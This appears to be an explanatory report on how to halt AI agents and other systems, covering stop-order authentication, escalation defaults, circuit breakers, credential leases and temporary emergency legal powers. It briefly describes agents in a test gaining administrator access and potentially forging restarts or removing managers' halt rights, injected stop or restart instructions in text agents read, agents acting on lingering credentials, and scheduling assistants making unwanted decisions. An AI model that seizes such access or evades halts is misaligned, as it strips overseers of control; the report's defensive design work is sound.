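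A *digital signature* can show who sent an order to halt an agent. The manager's device combines the order with a secret key to produce a code, and the program that controls the agent checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone alters the order, the check fails. An attacker could still copy a genuine order and resend it later, so each order also needs a unique number and an expiry time. The program must then check that the manager has the authority to halt that agent. None of this helps if an attacker steals the key or tricks the manager into signing. If the order comes by phone, staff can call the manager back on a number they already have.

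Checks also take time and sometimes reject genuine orders. With the earlier figures, the hospital should obey an unverified order whenever the chance of a real danger is above 1%, but that calculation treats the chance and the harms as fixed. An attacker who learns that a phone call is enough can change both, by calling every day or by waiting until a ward is down to its last doses.

The hospital can limit the damage from forged requests by requiring stricter checks when the consequences are more serious. An unverified caller could get a ten-minute pause, perhaps once a day, while a longer halt would need a signed order. A restart would need the strictest check, because a forged restart would undo a genuine stop.

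AI agents complicate this because they read emails and web pages written by outsiders. If an agent halted whenever it read an instruction to stop, anyone who could write to it could stop it, and a message claiming that the halt was over might restart it. Stop orders should therefore go to the program that controls the agent's access, where software can verify them regardless of how the model interprets the text.

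The signing keys must also be out of the agent's reach. In OpenAI's July test, some agents gained administrator access. An agent with that access might be able to issue a restart in a manager's name, or remove the manager's right to order a halt. A hospital needs at least one way to cut off the agent without relying on the login system, such as a switch in a locked room to which a few people have the key.

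## What should happen when nobody answers in time?

A hospital can settle who may halt its purchasing agent and how they prove their identity, and still receive the duplicate medicine because the manager doesn't answer the phone. An escalation rule therefore needs to specify whom to contact, how long to wait, and what happens if nobody answers. For example, the clerk pages the duty manager, and if the manager doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the ordering software freezes the agent's orders.

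Suppose managers take 10 minutes on average to reply, and their reply times follow an exponential distribution. This means the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the clerk has already waited. The chance of no reply after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/10), which is 22% after 15 minutes. If the clerk asks two managers at once and they reply independently, the chance that neither answers within 15 minutes is 0.22 × 0.22, or 5%.

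| Whom the clerk asks | No reply within 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| One manager | 22% |
| One manager, then a second after 7.5 minutes | 11% |
| Two managers at once | 5% |
| Three managers at once | 1% |

Managers are sometimes unreachable, such as when they are on a plane, and don't reply at all. If each is unreachable one time in ten, a single manager leaves 30% of requests unanswered, and a pair whose absences are unrelated leaves 9%. If the two attend the same meetings and are always unreachable together, the pair leaves 14%. After 15 minutes without a reply, the chance that a manager is unreachable has risen from 10% to 33%, so the clerk should try someone else.

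The default determines what happens in the remaining cases. Suppose an alarm is right 20% of the time, a missed stop does 99 units of harm and a false stop does 1, and any manager who answers makes the correct decision. If the agent carries on when nobody replies, the average harm to the hospital is 4.4 units per alarm with one manager and 1.0 with two. If orders are frozen when nobody replies, the average is 0.18 with one manager. In this example, changing the default therefore reduces harm more than adding a second manager.

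The default also affects what a manager can gain by staying silent. If the agent carries on by default, a manager who fears blame for a false stop can let the deadline pass, and nobody has visibly decided anything. When the default is to freeze, a manager who knows the extra stock is deliberate has to say so to prevent the freeze.

British railways had a default for missing signals in the nineteenth century. When a train stalled, its guard walked back along the line and fixed detonators to the rail, small charges that exploded under the wheels of the next train. The next train's driver had to stop and then proceed cautiously. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez found in a museum library, treated the absence of any signal after the explosion as a danger signal. If the guard was hurt or his lamp had gone out, the driver therefore could not assume that the line was clear. The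 rule applied only after a detonator had gone off, so it did not delay trains that had received no warning.

### Whom to ask, and how long to wait

An agent that is unsure what to do can run the escalation itself. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe worked out how it should plan whom to ask, how long to wait, and when to gain more time. They write a plan as a string of letters. In H(5)A, the human has up to five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. D is an action, such as postponing a meeting, that gains time but has drawbacks. In HDA, the agent asks the human, then postpones the meeting, and finally decides for itself.

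To compare plans, the agent needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, when each is likely to reply, how the harm from waiting grows, and how much harm and benefit a postponement would bring. The value of a decision made at time *t* is its quality minus the harm from waiting until *t*. The agent averages this value over the possible reply times and picks the plan with the highest average.

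With exponential reply times, the model implies a simple rule. The agent should keep waiting as long as

chance of a reply per minute × (quality of the human's decision − quality of the agent's) > cost of waiting per minute

Suppose a manager's decision is worth 50 units more than the agent's and replies take 10 minutes on average. The chance of a reply in the next minute is roughly 0.1, so waiting that minute is worth about 0.1 × 50, or 5 units. If the loss from waiting climbs steadily from zero and reaches 5 units a minute after five minutes, the agent should stop waiting then. If the decision matters ten times as much, the agent should wait 50 minutes. If the stakes are the original 50 units but the manager takes an hour on average to reply, the agent should wait less than one minute. If the loss per minute stays constant, the agent should either decide at once or wait indefinitely, because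 the comparison between waiting and deciding never changes.

Postponing is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. It is wasted if the human will almost certainly stay silent, and unnecessary if they usually reply within a minute.

Scerri and colleagues had seen the effects of a bad default in their own office. Their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants, each named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people to give talks. The first version learned from examples when to ask its user, and then waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues sat in meeting rooms because one person's assistant was still waiting for an answer.

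The researchers added a time-out: after five minutes without a reply, the assistant decided for itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced a choice. Another volunteered Tambe for a talk that Tambe did not want to give. It also cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. An assistant also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its learned rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

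The reply times help explain why the time-out worked so badly. Users took about five minutes on average to reply at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. If those times were exponentially distributed, 63% of desk replies but only 8% of handheld replies would have arrived within five minutes. People away from their desks had therefore left most of their decisions to the assistant, including those it made badly.

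In the repaired version, the assistant planned the whole sequence in advance. It assigned a heavy penalty to a wrong cancellation, so it asked first. It penalized each further postponement more than the last and in effect forbade the fourth. Users could also set their own rules, such as no meetings at lunchtime. The system handled nearly 700 meetings over seven months in 2000, and Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four mistakes recurred after the change.

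This evidence is encouraging but limited. The ten users belonged to the research group, nobody ran the old and new versions side by side, and the model is based on the assumption that a user who replies is right. Some people also began arriving at meetings early in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

Most of the successful plans ended with the assistant making the decision. That is reasonable for a meeting, but an agent should not decide whether to halt itself. The hospital should give the last step to the program that controls the agent's access. That program could pause the agent for ten minutes, page two managers, and freeze orders if neither replies.

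### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

The parties can agree beforehand on a trigger that takes effect automatically, for cases where there is no time to ask anyone or thousands of people need the same answer at once. Stock exchanges do this with *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when prices move too far in a day. American exchanges adopted them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. China introduced one at the start of 2016 and withdrew it within a week.

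| | United States | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 7% fall: 15-minute halt | 5% rise or fall: 15-minute halt |
| Second threshold | 13% fall: 15-minute halt | 7% rise or fall: closed for the day |
| Third threshold | 20% fall: closed for the day | None |

In the US, the first two thresholds stop applying at 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. The US breaker halted trading only once before 2020, and then four times in ten days as the pandemic spread. On 16 March it halted trading one second after the market opened.

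In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges reviewed the four halts with advisers from trading firms and concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Second-to-second price swings shrank after trading resumed. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices usually swing most, so part of the calming would probably have happened anyway. On three of the four days the market closed below the level at which it had halted. This doesn't mean the breaker failed, because it is meant to give people time to think rather than to hold prices up.

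The Chicago futures exchange was not connected to the automatic signal, so its staff halted trading by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during these delays. The delays were short because the stock exchange had opened the call before the market reached the threshold.

China's breaker closed the market on two of its first four days. On the second, 7 January, prices fell 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. When it resumed, the fall reached 7% in one minute, DW reported, and the market shut for the day. Only half an hour of the morning session had passed, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. In a statement in Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it denied that the breaker was the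 main cause of the slump but blamed it for a "magnet effect", in which investors sell faster as a halt approaches.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a model by finance professor Hui Chen and colleagues that explains how this could happen. A halt leaves investors with shares they cannot sell, so fewer people want to hold shares when a halt looks likely. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. In American futures data from 2013 to 2020, the researchers found that prices did become more volatile as the market neared the threshold.

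This pattern may have another explanation, because a market that has fallen 6% in a day is usually in turmoil for other reasons. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, studied the same March 2020 halts and found that traders held back just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. China's design was more obviously flawed because its thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US. A market that reopened 5% down could fall only slightly further before it closed for the day.

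Chen advises regulators to set thresholds wide enough for a market's normal swings, and to consider direct signs of disorderly trading as well as price. He saw no such signs in March 2020 and doubts that the halts were needed. The advice also applies to the hospital. If the wards know that purchasing freezes after 100 orders in a day, they will order early on busy days and reach the limit sooner. A freeze triggered by identical orders would give them no reason to rush.

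### A system that acts at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes pass out in tight turns or react too late to avoid hitting the ground. The US Air Force fits its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs steeply, then gives control back.

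In the Air Force article *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn and fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor could only call "recover" over the radio. An automatic system pulled the aircraft out of its dive when the student was less than four seconds from death.

The system's designers gave it three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose. A system that took over early would keep interrupting them, and they would want to switch it off. Waiting until the last moment almost eliminates false stops, because a pilot who hasn't pulled up by then almost certainly isn't going to. The first pilot it saved was diving to fire at a ground target, and according to Air Force Magazine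 the system recovered the aircraft at the last possible second.

Such a late intervention needs a known deadline and a quick, reliable recovery. In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By 2016 the Air Force had counted four pilots saved, and Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports two later cases about six months apart. Cases in which the pilot was unconscious are unusually good evidence that the system saved the pilot, since nobody else could have flown the aircraft.

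The hospital could copy the design where its supplier allows cancellation within 60 minutes. If cancelling takes five minutes, the software could warn staff at once, leave the decision to them for 50 minutes, and cancel a suspected duplicate order only if nobody has responded. This would not work for an agent that may be leaking data, because nobody knows in advance when the last safe moment to stop it is. In that case the automatic stop has to trigger early, and the hospital has to accept more false stops.

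### Permission that lapses unless someone renews it

All of these defaults are triggered by a warning. A permission to run that expires automatically can also stop the process when nobody has noticed a danger, or when contact is lost with whoever should be watching.

The oldest version is the *dead-man's control* on trains, which applies the brakes if the driver stops pressing a handle or pedal. The control detects only whether something is pressing the handle or pedal. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of the driver's leg held the pedal down. The train derailed and seven people died. Software that renews an agent's permission whenever the agent reports that it is running has the same weakness.

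Computer scientists call a permission of this kind a *lease*. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for networks in which many computers keep their own copies of a shared file. A computer with a lease may rely on its copy for a short, fixed time, during which the server does not change the file without the computer's approval. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server can wait for the lease to run out and then make the change, without finding out what happened. The computer's clock and the server's clock have to run at nearly the same speed, or the computer may keep using its copy after the server has treated the lease as finished.

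A lease limits how long an unreachable agent can run, but it also makes the agent depend on the renewal service. Suppose the hospital's agent has a 60-minute lease and renews it every 30 minutes. If it loses contact, it can keep ordering for up to an hour. It will also keep working through any failure of the renewal service shorter than 30 minutes. A 10-minute lease, renewed every five minutes, cuts the maximum overrun to 10 minutes, but then a failure of just over five minutes can stop purchasing. A hospital that wants short leases therefore needs a very reliable renewal service.

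For AI agents, the lease is usually a credential with an expiry time. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp describe a common failure they call "ghost execution", in which an agent keeps acting on a still-valid credential after its task is over. An expiry time limits how long this can last, but they regard it as only a practical aid, because authority ought to end when the reason for it ends. For example, if the hospital changes supplier on the 10th, an agent with permission until the 31st could keep ordering from the old one for three weeks.

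They also warn against asking people to confirm everything. Someone who has to approve a renewal every ten minutes will soon grant the agent broad permission just to stop the requests. The hospital could ask a person each day to renew the agent's power to place large orders, and let software renew its power to read stock levels.

Some researchers want to apply the idea to the chips that run AI models. In 2024, James Petrie described a scheme in which an AI chip works only while it has a current licence from a regulator. Chips could check the licence without an internet connection. If the regulator did not renew a data centre's licences, the data centre would stop without anyone having to enter the building or persuade its owner.

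However, a lapsed chip licence halts everything on the chip, so stopping a dangerous model in a data centre may also stop a hospital's software running there. Licences that last for weeks are also too slow for a sudden failure, while licences that last for hours would make many services depend on one issuer. The issuer could switch off computing in other countries, so those countries would have good reason to refuse the scheme. It looks more useful for enforcing a decision that a government has already made than for emergencies.

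### When halting is the wrong default

Bucci and colleagues recommend that software refuse an action whenever it cannot check the agent's authority. They allow exceptions for emergency access, for safety-critical systems, and for cases where refusing would do more harm than continuing, as long as someone has designed and justified the exception in advance. An agent that runs a cooling system or a ventilator would qualify, because stopping it can cause harm.

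On 5 July 2013, a crew parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec. The crew set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air slowly leaked out, and shortly before one in the morning the train rolled towards the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. According to Perez, the authorities responded with new rules on how to secure a stopped train.

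The engine looked like the source of the danger, but it was also keeping the train from moving. An organisation should therefore find out what a process prevents while it is running before making a halt the default. Chemical engineers do this by defining a plant's *safe state* in advance, with valves open or closed as the process requires. Many plants are built to move into that state if they lose power or a signal.

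Such a default can defeat even an attack on the safety equipment. In 2017 intruders tried to reprogram the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, later named Triton, accidentally triggered a shutdown, which led investigators to discover it.

For the hospital, the right default depends on the action as well as the agent. If nobody answers a question about a third identical order, the software should hold the order. If nobody answers the agent's request to replace the last dose of an antidote, the software should place the order, up to a fixed quantity. A patient could die if the antidote is missing, which is worse than wasting money on a surplus dose. In the earlier threshold, *C* is therefore larger than *H*, so halting is right only when the order is more likely than not to be a mistake.

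### Decisions delegated at machine speed

The problem is hardest for armed forces, because both waiting and acting can kill people. Systems such as Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles, destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds. That is too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so a commander has to decide beforehand when the system may fire. The dispute is over how far to extend such advance decisions to attacks on people, vehicles and ships.

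The main argument for extending them is speed, since a force that waits for approval may lose to an opponent whose weapons fire without it. Advance delegation may also involve better judgement, because a commander who sets limits the day before has time for legal advice and argument, which an operator with a few seconds does not. But nobody can foresee every situation, and an enemy can feed false information to a system that follows fixed rules.

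Burak Oktenli, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts the argument from speed but wants weapons built so that they cannot bypass the commander's authority. Before a high-stakes action, the weapon would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. It could gather more sensor data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval. The check would sit outside the AI model, because an enemy who can influence the model's inputs might cause it to treat an attack as authorised.

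Oktenli says this does not slow weapons down to human speed. That is true for routine actions, but a strike that needs a person's approval has to wait for that approval. If weapons abort by default, an enemy could also jam the radio link and stop every weapon that depends on it from firing. Firing by default would be worse, because jamming would then remove human control when the system's information is least reliable. A force that expects jamming could delegate the authority to fire in advance, limited to a named type of target, a marked area and a few hours.

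A different proposal would set a minimum time for human thought. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik for Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay, and defences against incoming munitions would be exempt. The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of self-driving cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a basic picture of the situation, and their understanding improves little after seven.

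Drivers are only loosely comparable to someone judging whether a blip on a screen is a warship, and Viteznik acknowledges that direct research is scarce. The proposal's own example also raises doubts about the five-second figure. In 2003 an American Patriot battery, whose operator had less than ten seconds to react, shot down a British Tornado jet. Viteznik accepts that five seconds might not have prevented the shootdown.

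The five-second rule also sets no default for when nobody answers. A weapon that waited five seconds and then fired because nobody had objected would comply with it. Oktenli's abort rule would prevent this, and Viteznik's minimum would stop a force from making Oktenli's waiting period too short for anyone to use. Together, they would require that people have a real chance to decide and that silence be treated as a refusal, except against incoming fire, where holding back is not a safe default.

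## How can emergency powers to stop a system be kept temporary?

An emergency power to stop a system is useful only if people can use it before they have proved the system dangerous. But this also lets them halt a harmless system, or keep one halted long after the danger has passed. Many laws deal with this by letting the holder of the power issue an order on weak evidence and without first hearing the other side, but only for a short time. The holder must give reasons, someone else can review the order, and extending it requires fresh evidence that it is still needed.

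Under this arrangement, the hospital manager could order the 48-hour purchasing freeze on the clerk's word alone, but would need new evidence to renew it, such as a record showing that the supplier's confirmations were still not arriving.

### Four American time limits

A *temporary restraining order* forbids someone to do something until a court can hold a hearing. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, a judge may issue one without notifying the other side only if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable injury will happen before that side can respond. *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* requires the order to describe the injury and the reason for giving no notice. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the court must hold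 the hearing as early as possible. If the party that obtained the order does not pursue its case at the hearing, the court must dissolve the order.

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, gives a similar power to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). When pollution presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment, the EPA can sue to stop it. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the agency can issue its own order, which takes effect at once and lasts up to 60 days. If the EPA sues within that time, the order lasts another 14 days, or longer if the court allows.

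The standard of proof is low. EPA's *Section 303 of the Clean Air Act* (1999), guidance for the agency's staff, interprets the law as requiring a reasonable cause for concern. Staff need no formal risk assessment, and they may act before they fully understand the cause or extent of the danger, though a purely speculative risk is not enough. The company should get a chance to comment unless the delay could cause harm. Court review is a weak check, because EPA believes that companies cannot challenge an order in court until the agency tries to enforce it. Even then, a court would overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", a test that leaves the agency wide discretion. The 60-day limit is therefore a main restraint on the agency.

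The War Powers Resolution of 1973 uses a similar time limit, though it applies to military action rather than to stopping a system. The president may start military action without approval but must notify Congress within 48 hours and end the action within 60 days unless Congress approves an extension, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*. According to Bangor Daily News (2026), the president can seek another 30 days if the safe withdrawal of troops requires it.

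Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the U.S. president can declare an emergency and then use special powers that other laws grant. The emergency ends after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue.

| Law | Who may act | On what evidence | Time limit | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining order without notice | A judge, at one party's request | Sworn facts showing immediate, irreparable injury | 14 days | The judge, or the other party by consent |
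| Clean Air Act | EPA | Reasonable cause for concern | 60 days | EPA for 14 days by suing, then a court |
| War Powers Resolution | The president | No set standard, but a report to Congress | 60 days, plus 30 to withdraw | Congress |
| National Emergencies Act | The president | The president's own judgement | One year | The president |

### Do the time limits hold?

An oil refinery on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, restarted in February 2021 and had at least four harmful releases by mid-May. The first spread an oily mist over nearby homes, where many people drink rainwater from cisterns, and 70 of the first 135 cisterns with test results were contaminated. On 14 May, EPA's *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021) required the owner, Limetree Bay, to stop refining. Limetree had idled the plant a day earlier after a fire, and it protested that EPA had no legal authority to issue the order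 (St. Croix Source, *Limetree Protests EPA Shutdown, Calls Order Unlawful*).

The government sued on 12 July, a day before the order would have lapsed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint and Reaches Agreement on Stipulation with Limetree Bay* describes an agreement, filed with the lawsuit, in which Limetree promised to remove the danger before restarting any part of the refinery and to give at least 90 days' notice first. The deadline worked as Congress intended, because it brought the case before a court without ending the halt. But this was an easy test, since Limetree had no plans to restart at the time.

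The war with Iran was a harder case. It began on 28 February 2026, the president notified Congress on 2 March, and the 60-day limit ran out on 1 May. On 30 April, the defence secretary argued that a ceasefire that month had paused or stopped the clock, according to OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026). The president then declared that the hostilities had "terminated". Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) reports that Democrats rejected the argument because a naval blockade was still in place. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) also disputes that the ceasefire stopped the clock.

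Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration planned to restart the 60-day count if fighting with Iran resumed. Under that interpretation, a president could fight for 59 days, pause, and then begin another 60-day period. Congress did not try to enforce the deadline, according to PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026).

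Both laws set a 60-day limit and require someone other than the holder of the power to approve a long extension. They differ in what happens on day 61 if nobody acts. A refinery's owner can restart the plant without asking anyone, so the agency loses its power unless it goes to court. Soldiers keep taking orders from the president, so Congress has to act to enforce the deadline. An expiry date is most reliable when people who want the power to end can behave as if it has ended. An AI company that shut down its own model under an order could restart it once the order expired, but a company whose chips had stopped because a regulator let their licence lapse could not restart them on its own.

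### Who renews the power?

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act partly because several old emergencies, including one from 1933, had never ended. The Act requires emergencies to be renewed each year, but they can still last for decades because the president can renew them with a short notice and no vote. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades.

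Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end an emergency at the Mexican border, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions. In 2023 President Biden signed a resolution from Congress ending the covid emergency, which the White House had already planned to end a month later.

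An emergency can last a long time without being an abuse. The Iran emergency supports economic sanctions that Congress has often wanted to keep. But Congress could write a policy that lasts for decades into ordinary law, and the yearly renewals have not forced it to do so.

A *sunset clause* gives a law itself an expiry date, so the legislature has to vote to keep it. Sunset clauses have had mixed results. The Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly postponed the date, then made 14 of them permanent. The government used one of the other two, which let it demand business records, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection when the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015. The provision lapsed in 2020 after the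 two houses failed to agree on an extension.

Parliament extended Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 through renewals and new versions until 2000, when it passed a permanent law.

These cases suggest that an expiry date seldom ends a power by itself, but it gives opponents a chance to challenge the power when new facts have come out. They cannot show how often sunset clauses work, because powers that lapsed quietly are less well known than those that lasted.

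People who can renew their own powers have a reason to keep extending them. They get the blame if they let a halt lapse and harm follows, while a needless extension mostly hurts others. An outside reviewer is less biased but knows less. Suppose an agency has ordered 100 halts, of which 70 are still needed after 60 days and 30 are not. If the agency decided which to extend, it would end 10% of the needless halts and wrongly end 1% of the needed ones. A court would end 60% of the needless halts and wrongly end 5% of the needed ones.

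| Who decides | Needless halts that continue | Needed halts that end too soon |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | 27 | 0.7 |
| A court | 12 | 3.5 |

The court ends 15 more needless halts than the agency does, but also allows 2.8 more dangerous restarts. This is worthwhile if extending a needless halt does more than about a fifth (2.8 ÷ 15) as much harm as a dangerous restart. That could be true of a faulty booking agent that many businesses rely on, but not of a model that might help someone cause a mass-casualty attack. For dangers of that size, outside review is still valuable, but the halt should continue while the court decides, as it does under the Clean Air Act once EPA has sued.

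### Halts that end on proof of repair

A halt can also last until someone shows that the system is safe. When the second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed two days later, the last of the main regulators to do so. Perez recounts that the FAA's order took effect at once, except that aircraft already in the air could complete their flights. The FAA acted before anyone had established the cause, so it needed about as little evidence as EPA did. Its delay shows that a regulator can be slow to stop a system even when the standard of proof is low enough to allow a quick stop.

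The order had no end date. The FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, once it had specified the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying again. Returning to service also required new software, pilot training and a fresh review of the design. Under a 60-day limit, the FAA would have had to renew the grounding ten times.

Proof of repair need not include a full explanation of the failure. The FAA grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, after two battery incidents in January 2013, and let airlines resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Perez notes that neither grounding had to last until the accident investigation was complete.

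This kind of halt gives the company a reason to make repairs quickly, since it cannot end the halt by waiting. However, the regulator never has to justify keeping the halt in force. If the regulator asks for proof that nobody can provide, or is slow to look at the evidence, the halt becomes a ban. Boeing and the airlines had the money and expertise to press for a decision, but a small AI company might not.

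Repair is also harder to define for an AI model than for an aircraft. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 on a government order, they returned after a fix for one demonstrated way around their safeguards. The fix did not rule out others. An order that lasts until a model is "safe" might therefore never end, while one that lasts until a single flaw is fixed might end too soon. It would be better for the order to name the tests the model must pass and who will run them.

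EPA's order to Limetree similarly required the company to hire independent auditors who had not worked for the refinery in the previous three years and would not take other work from it for three years afterwards. The auditors had to send their findings to EPA and the company at the same time, without showing the company a draft. EPA could then allow an early restart if it was satisfied with the audits and the company's repair plan.

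Some dangers pass without a repair. On 18 November 1971, a federal court in Alabama curtailed work at 27 steelmaking facilities near Birmingham because soot and dust had reached levels harmful to health. According to EPA's guidance, the weather improved the next day and the court lifted its order. When a measurement shows directly whether the danger is present, a halt can end as soon as the reading returns to normal, so the legal limit on how long the halt may last hardly matters.

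### The deepwater drilling moratorium

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Department of the Interior then ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. According to Perez, drilling companies challenged the order and a federal judge blocked it. The judge called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and objected that the department had treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed.

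The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded the companies more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2013 because it read the judge's injunction as forbidding only the first order. Judicial review did not restore drilling, because the department could replace the order faster than the courts could settle what it was allowed to do.

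The department lifted the second moratorium in October 2010, but it took until the end of February 2011 to approve the first permit for the kind of drilling it had halted. Rigs left the Gulf in the meantime, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites estimates that deepwater permits fell by about 71% and that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. These figures come from an article critical of the moratorium, and the spill itself and the stricter safety rules that followed may have caused some of the losses.

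Even so, the moratorium shows that a halt can keep doing damage after the order ends. A rig under contract elsewhere does not return on the day the ban lifts. Similarly, customers of a halted AI service may move to a competitor, and its engineers may take other jobs. An unnecessary halt can therefore do much more than six times as much damage if it lasts six months instead of one. This is a reason to start with a short, narrow order and to check individual systems early so that the safe ones can resume.

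### Expiring orders for AI

Perez proposes a power of this kind for AI agents. An oversight agency could order companies that run the underlying infrastructure, such as cloud providers and firms that host models, to interrupt an activity when that is necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to:

- identify the activity and limit disruption to other users
- state its reasons
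- expire after a short period set by law, unless the agency shows afresh that it is necessary
- specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them

Anyone affected could get a prompt review. The first requirement addresses the judge's complaint about the drilling moratorium, and the fourth is based on the aircraft groundings. The expiry date protects companies from a regulator that never checks their repairs.

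Perez does not say how long the period should be or who should approve a renewal. The history of the Clean Air Act is some help on length. Until 1990, EPA's emergency orders lasted only 24 hours unless the agency sued. Congress then raised the limit to 60 days, and EPA's guidance says the 1990 changes made the power much more useful. Even with the longer limit, the agency had used its new authority against a specific source only three times by April 1999. Experience with national emergencies suggests that an agency seeking renewal should have to persuade a court or another independent body.

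The law should also say what counts as a new order. Otherwise, an agency that was refused a renewal could issue a new order on the same facts, much as the Interior Department replaced its moratorium. The law could prevent this by counting all orders based on the same evidence towards one time limit.

A company could wait out an order that has an expiry date by making no repairs, having its lawyers contest the order for 60 days, and then switching the same system back on. Limetree's case suggests that expiry should end only the agency's power to act alone. A lawsuit kept that order in force, and the agreement tied any restart to repairs. If staff cannot go to court in time, EPA's guidance also advises them to get the company to agree in writing to pause the clock and give notice of changes in its operations. But a company that is waiting for the order to expire has no reason to sign, so the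 agency has to be ready to sue.

A company could also relaunch the system under another name. EPA's order applied to any successor to the refinery's owners. An order about AI could likewise cover the activity, whichever version of the model carries it out.

An order may also lapse too soon, before anyone understands the fault. Limetree's auditors had up to 42 days, and the company had until day 56 to submit its repair plan, which left EPA four days to judge the plan before the order expired. AI models are far less well understood than refineries, so their faults may take longer to diagnose. If an agency has learned nothing new by day 60, it has only its original evidence, which may not count as a fresh showing.

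To help keep emergency powers temporary, a renewal should require evidence that the danger persists, but not an explanation of its cause. The Boeing 787's return to service shows that regulators can manage a danger before the investigation is complete. An AI agency could show that the harmful behaviour still appears in tests, or that nobody has changed the part of the system that produced it.

The agency may also know little because the company has withheld its logs. If courts refused to renew orders in such cases, companies would gain by withholding them. The law could instead treat a refusal to hand over relevant records as grounds for an extension. A company that cooperated fully would be entitled to a decision on the date the order expires, even if the cause was still unknown.

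## Who can halt a running AI system, and what have AI companies done?

Only someone who controls part of an AI system can halt it, and several organisations usually share control of an agent. Suppose the hospital rents its model from an AI company, runs the agent's program on a cloud company's server and orders through the supplier's website. The manager has the authority to stop the agent, but other companies own most of the systems it depends on.

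### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six points at which someone can halt a running agent. A halt at any one of them leaves something going.

| Halting point | Who usually controls it | What carries on after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The AI company | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's tools | The organisation using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route |
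| The server running the agent's program | That organisation or its cloud company | The model, and the program too if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The AI company | The program, with requests to its tools already sent |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls only cover who acquires them |
| The power supply | The data centre or the electricity company | Whatever the agent has set going outside the building |

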